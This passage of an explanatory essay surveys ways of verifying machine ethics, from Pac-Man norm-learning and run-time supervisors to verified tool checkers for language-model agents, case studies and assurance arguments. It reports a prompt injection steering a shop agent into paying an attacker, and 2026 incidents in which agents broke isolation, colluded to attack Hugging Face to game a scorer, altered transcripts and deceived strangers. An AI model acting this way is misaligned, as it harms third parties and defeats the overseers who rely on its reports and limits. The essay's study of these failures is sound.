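The result also depends on the probabilities in the model. Suppose a route includes two moves beside the playground, and the wind has a 10 per cent chance of blowing the drone into it on each move. The drone then avoids the playground with probability 0.9² = 0.81, which passes. If the true chance is 15 per cent, the probability is 0.85², or about 0.72, which fails even though the proof was correct.

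Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tried a larger problem, keeping a pole balanced on a moving cart. The model had 50,000 states and over three million transitions, and checking each obligation took about 20 to 25 seconds on an old laptop processor. But the model was an approximation built from recorded runs in which the cart moved at random, so the proof applies to the real cart only to the extent that those recordings represent its behavior.

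This kind of analysis sometimes finds a fault in the rules before anyone checks a machine. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars, into a related logic. They derived that a car may follow the rules and still help cause an accident.

### Filtering actions at run time

An alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and check each action just before the agent takes it. Neufeld and co-workers developed a normative supervisor that does this with a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. At every step, the supervisor turns the labels of the current state into facts, adds the norms as rules, and uses the prover to derive which actions are forbidden. The agent then takes the action it ranks highest among those that remain. If none remains, the supervisor counts the rules that each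 action would break and allows the actions that break the fewest.

The 2024 version counts something as a violation when the prover can prove that it is obligatory but can't prove that it has happened. A robot that had to alert the nurse would therefore be in violation unless its records showed that it had done so. This is sensible for a machine with incomplete information, though it will produce some false alarms.

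The researchers tested the supervisor on the video game Pac-Man. The player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A "power pellet" briefly makes the ghosts edible, and each is worth 200 points, but the norm forbids eating them. A supervised player still ate a few, and Neufeld reports that this happened in states where every available action broke a norm. For example, a player in a narrow passage with an edible ghost on each side may have no permitted move.

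An early trial, in which the norm protected only the blue ghost, produced a different kind of failure. The player and the ghost moved onto the same power pellet at the same moment. The move broke no norm when the supervisor checked it, but the game made the ghost edible before resolving the collision, so the player ate it. Any check that precedes an action has this weakness, because the situation can change in between.

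The supervisor also can't plan. In Neufeld's example, a self-driving car that chose its route without regard to the rules arrives at a private road it may not enter. The supervisor makes it turn round, which wastes time. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. A car that had considered the rules from the start would have avoided this choice. In one small version of Pac-Man, supervision sharply reduced the player's scores and the share of games it won.

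One remedy is to use the prover during training, so that the agent learns to avoid such situations. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, penalizes the agent whenever the prover shows that its action is forbidden. This method needs a function that labels each state with the facts that hold in it, but no model of how the environment works. The labels still have to be right, and what the agent learns from the penalties has to be tested.

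### Restraining bolts and Pac-Man

Restraining bolts, named after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids under control, also work through training. In the original technique, engineers write specifications in temporal logic, and the agent earns extra reward whenever it satisfies one.

AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account by the technique's later developers, explains why this works poorly for norms. Take the rule that a car must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. Logically, the car satisfies the rule whenever there are no pedestrians, so it earns the extra reward for driving along an empty street and may delay its arrival to collect more. In some scenarios, the agent either ignores the norm or procrastinates like this, whatever the size of the rewards.

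*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalises violations and gives no reward for compliance. A small automaton follows the game, deducts points when a norm's violation specification is satisfied, and then resets so that it can detect later violations.

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues added a way to calculate how large the penalties must be. They proved that, with those penalties, an agent that learns optimal behaviour will break the norms as little as possible, giving priority to the highest-ranked ones. The calculation took up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small grid world, so it was not feasible for Pac-Man. In the 2026 Pac-Man experiments, they instead searched for good penalties by trial and error and measured the results.

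The maze was 5 squares by 18, with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wandered at random. The highest possible score was 1,795. Besides the ban on eating ghosts ("vegan"), the norms included a permission to eat blue ghosts, a duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points ("hungry"), and a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. The researchers combined these into six sets and trained agents with two standard neural-network methods, DQN and PPO. For each set they tried 100 combinations of penalties, each between 50 and 5,000 points. They then trained 20 new policies with the chosen penalties and had each play 10,000 games.

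| Norms | Method | "Hungry" violations per game | "Vegan" violations per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.647 | 3.712 | 84% |
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.644 | 85% |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.121 | – | 82% |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83% |
| Both, with "hungry" first | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18% |
| Both, with "hungry" first | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 82% |

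The simple ban worked very well. Agents trained with PPO ate a forbidden ghost about once in 208 games, while agents trained without the norms ate more than three per game. When the two norms conflict and "hungry" has priority, the best an agent can do is eat exactly one ghost per game, and PPO came close to that. DQN broke the more important norm in 41 per cent of games and lost most of them. Both methods had the same norms, so the failure lies in the learning. A guarantee that applies only to an agent that "learns optimal behaviour" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because training may not produce such an agent.

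The DQN agents never broke the duty to stand still after eating a ghost. They ate about 0.86 ghosts per game, so they had roughly 172,000 opportunities to break it in 200,000 games. If those opportunities were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the violation rate below about 1 in 57,000. This is strong evidence about those 20 policies in that maze, but a proof would also have covered the states that no game reached.

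In a second set of experiments, the agents saw images of the game instead of a list of its features. They learned the plain ban, with about one violation in 1,100 games. When they were allowed to eat blue ghosts, they ate a forbidden ghost in about one game in ten, partly because frightened ghosts turn pale and their colours become hard to tell apart. When norms conflicted, training on images failed to produce good policies. Even in these experiments, the automata that imposed the penalties received correct labels directly from the game. Neufeld and colleagues warn that noisy labels would cause undeserved and missed penalties, which can slow learning and make the policy worse.

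The best earlier method with neural networks averaged 0.06 violations of the plain ban per game. When eating blue ghosts was allowed, it averaged 0.03, between PPO's 0.024 and DQN's 0.053. The bolts had the advantage of more training games. The older supervisor averaged 0.02 to 0.04 violations of the ban, but in a larger maze where ghosts are easier to avoid.

These approaches produce different kinds of evidence:

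| Approach | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Model-checking a policy in a decision process | Proof about the model | The model's states and probabilities match the world |
| Normative supervisor | Run-time check of each action | The labels are correct and a permitted action exists |
| Restraining bolts with calculated penalties (2025) | Proof about an optimal agent | Training has found the optimal policy |
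| Restraining bolts in Pac-Man (2026) | Measured rate | The system will meet situations like those in the test |

### How much computing a check needs

The supervisor can run at every step because each check is small, and the time the prover needs grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. Checking every possible run in advance is much harder, even when the rules are simple.

In *Business Process Regulatory Compliance Is Hard* (2015), Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen proved that deciding whether at least one run of a company's work process complies with a set of conditional obligations is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check whether a proposed run complies, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a compliant run in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Deciding whether all runs comply is similarly hard, because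 a single non-compliant run shows that they don't, but there may be no short way to show that no such run exists.

If the home-care robot's plan for a day contains 30 yes-or-no choices, there are about a billion possible plans, and each extra choice doubles the number. Suppose each rule requires at least one of three things, such as "ring the nurse, ring the daughter or stay in the room". Checking one plan against the rules is quick, but finding a plan that satisfies all of them is an NP-complete problem.

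These results concern the worst case, and modern solvers can often solve very large problems that have a helpful structure. The difficulty of the general problem is therefore no reason to give up on a check, but an engineer can't promise that the check will still finish after someone adds ten rules.

Stenseke (2024) applied the same kind of analysis to moral theories in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, and found that most of the problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable in some respect. A utilitarian machine with ten options at each of ten steps, for example, has ten billion sequences to compare, before allowing for chance or for what other people do. A real machine therefore has to take shortcuts. An engineer can then prove only that it picks the best of the options it considered, which may not include the best one available.

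### What no checker can decide

Some problems have no general solution, however much time is available. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually finish or run for ever, a question known as the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever breaks the norm against ringing the patient's daughter without permission. Suppose one could. Take any program P that has no access to a telephone, and write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, rings the daughter without permission. The new program breaks the norm exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given P finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

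In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (2014), a paper prompted by autonomous weapons, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler describe an artificial variant of the trolley problem. One of the two choices is clearly better, but finding out which would mean solving the halting problem. The robot has all the relevant facts and still can't reliably work out what to do. The result rules out a program that is right in every situation of this kind, though a robot could still be right in most of them. It has little bearing on kitchens, where the right choice seldom depends on whether an arbitrary program will finish.

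In *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues conclude from Rice's theorem that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour.

Real computers have limited memory, so a checker could in principle go through all their states. This doesn't help much in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

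The better reply is that the theorem concerns a checker that must handle every program, whereas engineers can write a program that is easy to check, as with the aircraft and the Asimov robot. Melo and colleagues make this reply themselves, and propose building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned and requiring that the systems always halt. I find this a convincing answer to the theorem, but it requires engineers to give up unrestricted loops, keep the number of states small, and either leave out large learned components or confine them to a part that the proof doesn't cover. It doesn't help with systems already trained without these restrictions. The proofs also have to hold when the parts are combined, since each rule in the smart home that wouldn't evacuate looked harmless on its own.

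### Language-model agents and written policies

Large language models were not designed to be checked, so researchers are now putting checkable components around them. An agent built on such a model acts through tools, which are programs that issue refunds, cancel bookings or send emails. A checker placed between the model and its tools can block any call that breaks a policy.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) gives the example of a shop's agent that reads a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output and charges a price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. The LEANGUARD system expresses the shop's policy in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and proofs about them, and runs a tool only if the call meets its obligations. Its developers proved that the procedure for admitting calls agrees with the policy's meaning in temporal logic.

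When the checker included the broken rule and a hint in its refusal, agents recovered from 48 blocked actions, compared with 34 after a bare refusal. Four of the five models also completed more tasks. These figures measure how well agents cope with being blocked. They don't show whether the policy was written down correctly, and the checker would enforce a mistake in it just as strictly.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks the agent's whole plan before the agent starts, so it can avoid some of the dead ends that a step-by-step filter runs into. It verifies that every tool call meets that tool's stated conditions, that the plan can't get stuck halfway, and that every possible run obeys the policy. The proof assumes that each tool works as described. If an airline's system reports that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, the agent will continue with the verified plan as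 though the booking had been cancelled.

Other systems use logic for only part of the check. The policies in *Sapien* (2026) specify which sequences of tool calls an agent may make, but they can include conditions in ordinary language, which a language model judges. Like the delivery robot's detector, that model will sometimes be wrong, so somebody has to measure its error rate.

*interwhen* (2026) makes it easy to see where errors can enter. A language model turns the written policy into checking code, and the developers use Lean to verify that code. When the agent is about to issue a refund, a model fills in the order number, the account that will receive the money and the original method of payment, taking the last of these from the earlier conversation. The code then applies the rule. For a policy that refunds must go back to the original card unless the customer asks for store credit,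 the errors might be these:

| Stage | Possible error | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the policy | The code leaves out the exception for store credit | Compare its decisions with those of people who know the policy |
| Extracting the facts | The model copies the wrong card number from the conversation | Compare the extracted facts with the records |
| Checking | The code allows the refund although the cards differ | Prove that the code follows the formal rule |

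A single accuracy figure doesn't show these differences. Suppose testers find 30 wrong decisions in 1,000 refunds, then rerun the same cases with the facts entered by hand. If 12 errors disappear, extraction caused them. If the checking code has been proved correct, the other 18 come from the translation, and a more careful proof wouldn't remove any of them.

Translation is probably the weakest stage. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing systems typically leave it to a language model whose output nobody validates, so nothing guarantees that the formal policy is correct.

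*MANTRA* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It generates compliance checks and a separate model of how the agent's world works, then has a solver search for sequences of actions that one accepts and the other rejects. Each disagreement means that a check or the model is too strict or too lenient. For example, the solver could find a refund to store credit that the model of the shop allows and the check forbids. The search covers sequences only up to a fixed length, and it can't detect a mistake that the checks and the model share, such as counting "within 30 days" in working days.

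*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets a stricter standard: the written policy and the formal one should permit and forbid the same actions in every state the system can reach. Someone could at least try to meet this standard for the refund rule. But under "do not share sensitive data", two careful readers may disagree about whether a patient's address counts as sensitive when the robot gives it to a courier, and no formal policy can match both readings.

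## What case studies show and what they miss

Even if rules don't settle whether the robot can give a patient's address to a courier, someone can do a case study of one occasion when it did, examining who asked, what the courier needed, and what the patient had agreed to. The study may be a demonstration the builders arranged, a controlled trial, an assessment of a system already in use, or an investigation after something went wrong. These types differ mainly in who chose the situation and whether the result could have embarrassed them.

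### A demonstration by the builders

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the robot that followed MedEthEx. Their 2017 slides, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show how it chooses an action. The robot turns its sensor readings into perceptions, for example that the patient has refused her medicine. It then fills in a table with a row for each possible action, recording how far that action satisfies or violates each of the robot's duties. It compares the rows using a principle learned from earlier cases and picks the ethically preferable action.

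Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the patient alone scores +1 for respecting her wishes and −1 for preventing harm, and that reminding her again scores the reverse. Under the principle, the robot might respect her wishes until leaving her alone scores −2 for preventing harm. It would then accept her refusal of a vitamin tablet but remind her again about a heart drug. It could also justify the reminder by citing the principle and the cases it is based on.

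This kind of demonstration shows that the parts work together in a machine. But the builders chose the duties, the actions and the situations. If a rehearsal had gone badly, they could have corrected the program or shown a different situation, and readers would not have heard about it. The ethicists' agreement with the principles GenEth learned is separate evidence, and it doesn't show whether the robot perceives situations correctly.

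### Thirty-three attempts at a rescue

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, ran a test that their robot could fail. They put small wheeled robots in an arena and treated a 60-centimetre square of floor as a hole. One robot, A, had to reach a goal beyond the hole. Another, H, drove straight towards the hole, standing in for a human who couldn't see it.

Twice a second, A's software simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger to each robot. A simplified example in the paper has four moves and a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

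| A's next move | Danger to A | Danger to the human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Slow collision |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

A's possible moves differ in how dangerous they are to the human, so A takes the least dangerous one and drives into her path. If she were equally safe whatever A did, A would protect itself.

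In every run, robot A headed off robot H, a stand-in for a human, before it reached a hole. Winfield (2014) recalls in a blog post that the team wanted to report more than "we built it and it works just fine", so they added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. They ran this experiment 33 times. A rescued both robots in 3 runs, only one in 16, and neither in 14.

A had time to save at least one robot. The videos showed that A would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, turn, and arrive too late for either. Its controller kept no record of what it had been doing, so nothing made A stick to its first choice.

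A succeeded in 58 per cent of runs, and Winfield and colleagues attribute the rescues to noise. The robots never started from exactly the same place at exactly the same moment, so A sometimes detected one danger before the other. The success rate therefore partly reflects how much the starts varied. Even for that arena, with only 33 runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 41 and 73 per cent.

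Winfield had deliberately left out a rule for choosing which of the two to rescue, partly because he thought ethicists should write it. But robot A could have avoided much of its dithering with a rule that hardly anyone would dispute, such as finishing the rescue it had started. The trial also tested less than a rescue in the street would. Cameras above the arena tracked the robots, a laptop ran the simulation, and the researchers had programmed the layout in advance, so A never had to detect a hole on its own.

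### An emergency line in Copenhagen

Some assessments begin after a system is already affecting people. In Z-Inspection, a procedure developed by Roberto Zicari and colleagues, outside experts examine how people use a system, identify ethical tensions and recommend changes. They organise their findings under the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI. In a case published in 2021, a team of philosophers, doctors, lawyers, social scientists and engineers assessed software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest.

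Other researchers had already tested the software on recordings of past calls, where it recognised 84 per cent of cardiac arrests and dispatchers had recognised 73 per cent. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1 per cent and those who didn't recognised 90.5 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Researchers could not have predicted this from the recordings, because that test did not include dispatchers deciding whether to believe the software.

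People assessing the whole service can ask why the alerts helped so little. Perhaps dispatchers distrusted a warning that came without an explanation. Assessors can also ask whether callers with strong accents get the same help, and whether callers should know that software is listening. These questions don't produce a score, but the answers may matter more to a caller than another percentage point of accuracy.

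*Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) analyses a system closer to the home-care robot, though without using Z-Inspection. The system, ElliQ, is a talking companion for isolated older people who live alone. One concern the paper raises is authenticity in the relationship between person and robot, which a test about medicine reminders would not cover.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

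In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The independent account of the incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

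The investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, which is a good basis for describing the agents' conduct.

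Their motive is harder to establish, because the evidence is mostly the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what produced their actions. According to Wijk and colleagues, many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by permitted means, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. Agents noted that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it would help the others. Much of this effort was based on the mistaken expectation that the scorer would check their methods, which OpenAI had not set it up to do.

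*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares METR's account with two others. Hugging Face's forensic work suggested that the agents were looking for reference solutions they thought were stored there. OpenAI reports that most agents already had the correct answer but believed the scorer also required the intended method. OpenAI's account fits METR's fairly well, and nobody disputes whose agents did it.

The investigators report several limits on their work. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with them and could remove non-public information. The investigators could not run the main model involved. The agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. There was far too much text to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found no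 sign that the agents doing the analysis had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

The inquiry explained how the attack unfolded, but how the agents acquired the tendency was outside its scope. METR has asked for more access, including the ability to rerun the models, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted the access and editorial independence that air-crash investigators have.

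### From an incident to a rate

Of the tens of thousands of OpenAI agents launched in the test, 1,200 used the message board, and 700 of those joined an attack. That fraction doesn't give the chance that an OpenAI agent will join an attack, because the 1,200 recruited one another and the fraction leaves out the rest of the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a proper denominator for an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 19 actions in all. The published counts imply this breakdown:

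| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall rate is 8 per cent. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. If the runs had been independent, the true rate under these conditions would probably lie between 4 and 14 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, and the gap between the two named models is less certain than it looks in the table.

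The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. A company whose agents run with filters on and without open internet access can't use 8 per cent as an estimate of its own risk. AISI claims only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new".

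Repetition can also test an explanation, if researchers change one condition at a time. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the OpenAI incident. Agents that could not finish their task asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them, but none of the 70 agents in one comparison condition did. In another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted each other much more often when their instructions included a sentence saying they had been trained to collaborate. Those agents often considered that they might be in a test, which could raise or lower the rates.

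### What one case can prove

At its simplest, a case study proves that something is possible. The AISI incident showed that an agent can deceive a stranger, without being told to, in order to finish a task, which a sceptic could have called speculation before July 2026.

A case can also refute a general claim. Over 90 per cent of the agents already established on the message board joined the Hugging Face attack, but the LessWrong version includes one that judged the activity malicious and refused, so finding the board was not enough to make an agent join. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots (2016)* shows that the ability to predict harm to people does not by itself make a robot safe, since a robot needs the same ability to harm them efficiently. The robot in the study predicted how its actions would affect another robot standing in for a human, and acted to help. The researchers made it competitive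 or aggressive by changing a single line of code.

Close observation may reveal how a failure happened, as the videos of the dithering robot did. If A's wheels had slipped instead, the count would still have been 14 failures, but the remedy would have been different. A case study may also reveal something that everyone had left out, such as the Copenhagen dispatcher.

Case studies don't show how often a system behaves ethically. They also don't allow comparisons between systems, because each team picks its own case and, as Dennis notes, few examples are standard. The Andersons' robot looked after a patient and Winfield's intercepted another robot, so these studies can't show which was more ethical.

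A robot's success in one situation is a poor guide to how it will perform even in very similar ones. Robot A succeeded every time it had one robot to rescue. When there were two, it saved neither in 14 of 33 runs, with the same software and in the same arena. Failures generalize somewhat better, because an engineer who knows the cause can look for it in other machines. For example, any robot that reconsiders its choice twice a second, with nothing in its software to make it stick to that choice, may keep switching between options, whether it is rescuing people or delivering food.

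### Choosing the case and judging the result

If a robot behaves well in 3 of 10 situations and its builders publish only those 3, every published result is true, but a reader sees a perfect record. The builders may do this without being dishonest, because they may regard the other 7 as bugs to fix or as situations the robot was never meant for. Failures would be harder to leave out if the builders wrote down the situation, the number of runs and the expected outcome before each trial.

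Stating the expected outcome also makes judging less vague. Tolmeijer and colleagues use the term "face validity" for evaluations reporting that a few results came out as expected or look reasonable, and they note that it is often unclear what this means. Three of the 14 informal evaluations they counted were of this type, including one of a program that reasons about Hal and Carla. The home-care robot's builders can defend a third reminder to a reluctant patient as reasonable concern for her health, but they can also defend giving up after two as reasonable respect for her wishes. Because the robot passes either way, the trial doesn't test its ethics.

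Investigations after an incident have the opposite bias, because everyone knows that it ended badly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had turned out. Those who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the others did. Similarly, AISI now says that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved. That may well be right, but AISI also says that such settings were common practice. A fair judgement of the decision would count the earlier tests that ran with open access and caused no trouble, even though no incident reports were written about them.

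### Why ethics reasons from cases

Case studies have many weaknesses, but there is an older defence of them. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin argued that people often know what to do in a particular case with more certainty than they know which principle explains it. Both had worked with an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members, who had different religious and philosophical views, agreed about many particular cases but disagreed about the reasons.

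Casuistry, in its older sense, starts from a case with a clear answer and changes it in small steps. Suppose a lucid patient refuses a vitamin tablet from a robot, and the robot should leave her alone. In later versions the tablet is for her heart, then she is refusing it for a second morning, and then she also doesn't know what day it is. At each step someone has to say whether the change matters and why. Software can do something similar with *case-based reasoning*, which finds stored cases that resemble a new one and applies their conclusions to it. Bruce McLaren built such a program for the professional ethics of engineers. As with a test of consistency, someone first has to decide which cases are morally similar.

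A real case also contains details that someone writing a test item would not have thought to include. An item might say that "the patient refuses her tablet". An observer who spends a morning in her flat might learn that she refuses because the last one made her dizzy and she fell in the bathroom. In that case, the robot should tell the nurse about the dizziness instead of reminding the patient again.

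Case studies also depend on somebody's choice of details. Tod Chambers argued in *The Fiction of Bioethics* (1999) that the cases ethicists discuss are stories, written from a point of view that influences the verdict. METR's investigators were careful about this, but their public report shows how hard it is to avoid. Its account of how a typical agent came to join the attack combines quotations from three agents. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30. When an agent disguised a harmful software change with an innocent description, the AI analyst summarising the episode failed to make the deception clear. A second AI analyst, asked to review the summary, suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

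The objection is strong against a case that exists only as a written story, which has much the same fault as a test item whose details someone chose in advance. It is weaker when other people can check the original record. Winfield's team found the dithering because they had video of the whole run and could search it for behaviour they hadn't expected. Video also leaves things out, but not because someone decided halfway through the run what the story was about. It also helps to have accounts from several people. The nurse, the daughter and the patient would each describe the morning differently, and an assessor could use the differences to decide where to look.

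### When a trial contradicts a proof

Physical trials can also expose gaps in a proof. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* explains that before Dennis, Fisher and Winfield could verify a version of the rescue robot, they had to convert its numerical scores into logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who would suffer it. The property they proved in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* compares only the actions available at one moment, so a robot could satisfy it every half-second and still drive back and forth until both people had fallen in. An engineer who had seen the videos would know to add a property about whole runs, such as that the robot never abandons a feasible rescue except for a better one.

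In 2020, Matt Webster and colleagues turned this kind of correction into a method, which they call *corroborative verification and validation*. Their example is a robot that hands parts to a person assembling a table. It should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is ready to take the part. They examined the handover with a model checker, simulated tests, and experiments with people and a real robot. A model checker covers every run of a simplified model, a simulation covers fewer runs in more detail, and an experiment covers very few runs but includes real hands and sensors. When two methods disagree, the engineers look for the cause, correct the model, simulation or requirement, and repeat the process until the results agree.

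Suppose the formal model assumes that the robot recognises a ready person 95 per cent of the time, and the checker calculates that 95 per cent of handovers will succeed. In 100 trials, only 80 do. That result would be extremely unlikely if the model were right, so the engineers watch the recordings. They find that many people look at the robot's face when they are ready. The checker calculated correctly, but from the model's mistaken assumption that these people would look at the part.

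Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all three may share an assumption. If the engineers modelled, simulated and recruited only right-handed people, the results could match and the robot might still drop parts when working with left-handed people. Careful physical experiments are costly, but Nallur sees no alternative for anyone who wants reassurance about a robot's ethics.

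### Arguments that join the evidence

A hospital deciding whether to use the home-care robot would receive a proof, some scores and a few field reports, with no indication of how to combine them. Safety engineers have long handled this problem by writing an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

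Porter, Habli, McDermid and Kaas extended the idea to ethics in 2023, in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. The main claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. The supporting arguments concern its benefits, its harms and its effects on people's control over their own lives. An argument about justice then asks whether these fall fairly on everyone affected, and transparency supports the whole. Porter and colleagues work through a hypothetical driverless taxi service. For the home-care robot, part of the argument might look like this:

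| Claim | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It benefits patients | Field trial in which they miss fewer doses | Some of the extra doses were ones they had good reason to refuse |
| The risk of harm is tolerable | Proof that two recorded misses lead to an alert, and a measured error rate for detecting misses | A log showing a dose as taken when the patient had spat it out |
| It respects patients' wishes | Score on written refusals, and interviews with patients | One morning when it rang the daughter of a lucid patient who had objected |
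| Benefits and risks are fairly shared | Results by language and disability | Patients with speech difficulties get more unwanted calls |

Case studies are most useful in the last column, because one well-documented case can be enough to reopen a claim that a high average score seemed to support. When an incident is reported, the hospital can also use the column to look up which claim it affects and what else depended on that claim.

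The Alan Turing Institute in London has since built an open-source tool for writing and sharing such arguments. In 2025, Habli and colleagues proposed the BIG argument, which combines ethical acceptability with the safety of the whole system and is meant to cover general-purpose AI models as well as machines built for a single task.

None of these templates sets how much unwanted contact with relatives is worth one avoided hospital stay. Someone still has to judge that, but at least the judgement is written where a patient could object to it. A greater danger is that people write the argument to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the work on the safety case had missed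 the danger and had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway". A hospital that has already bought 200 robots would be under similar pressure, so it should have somebody outside the project fill in the last column.
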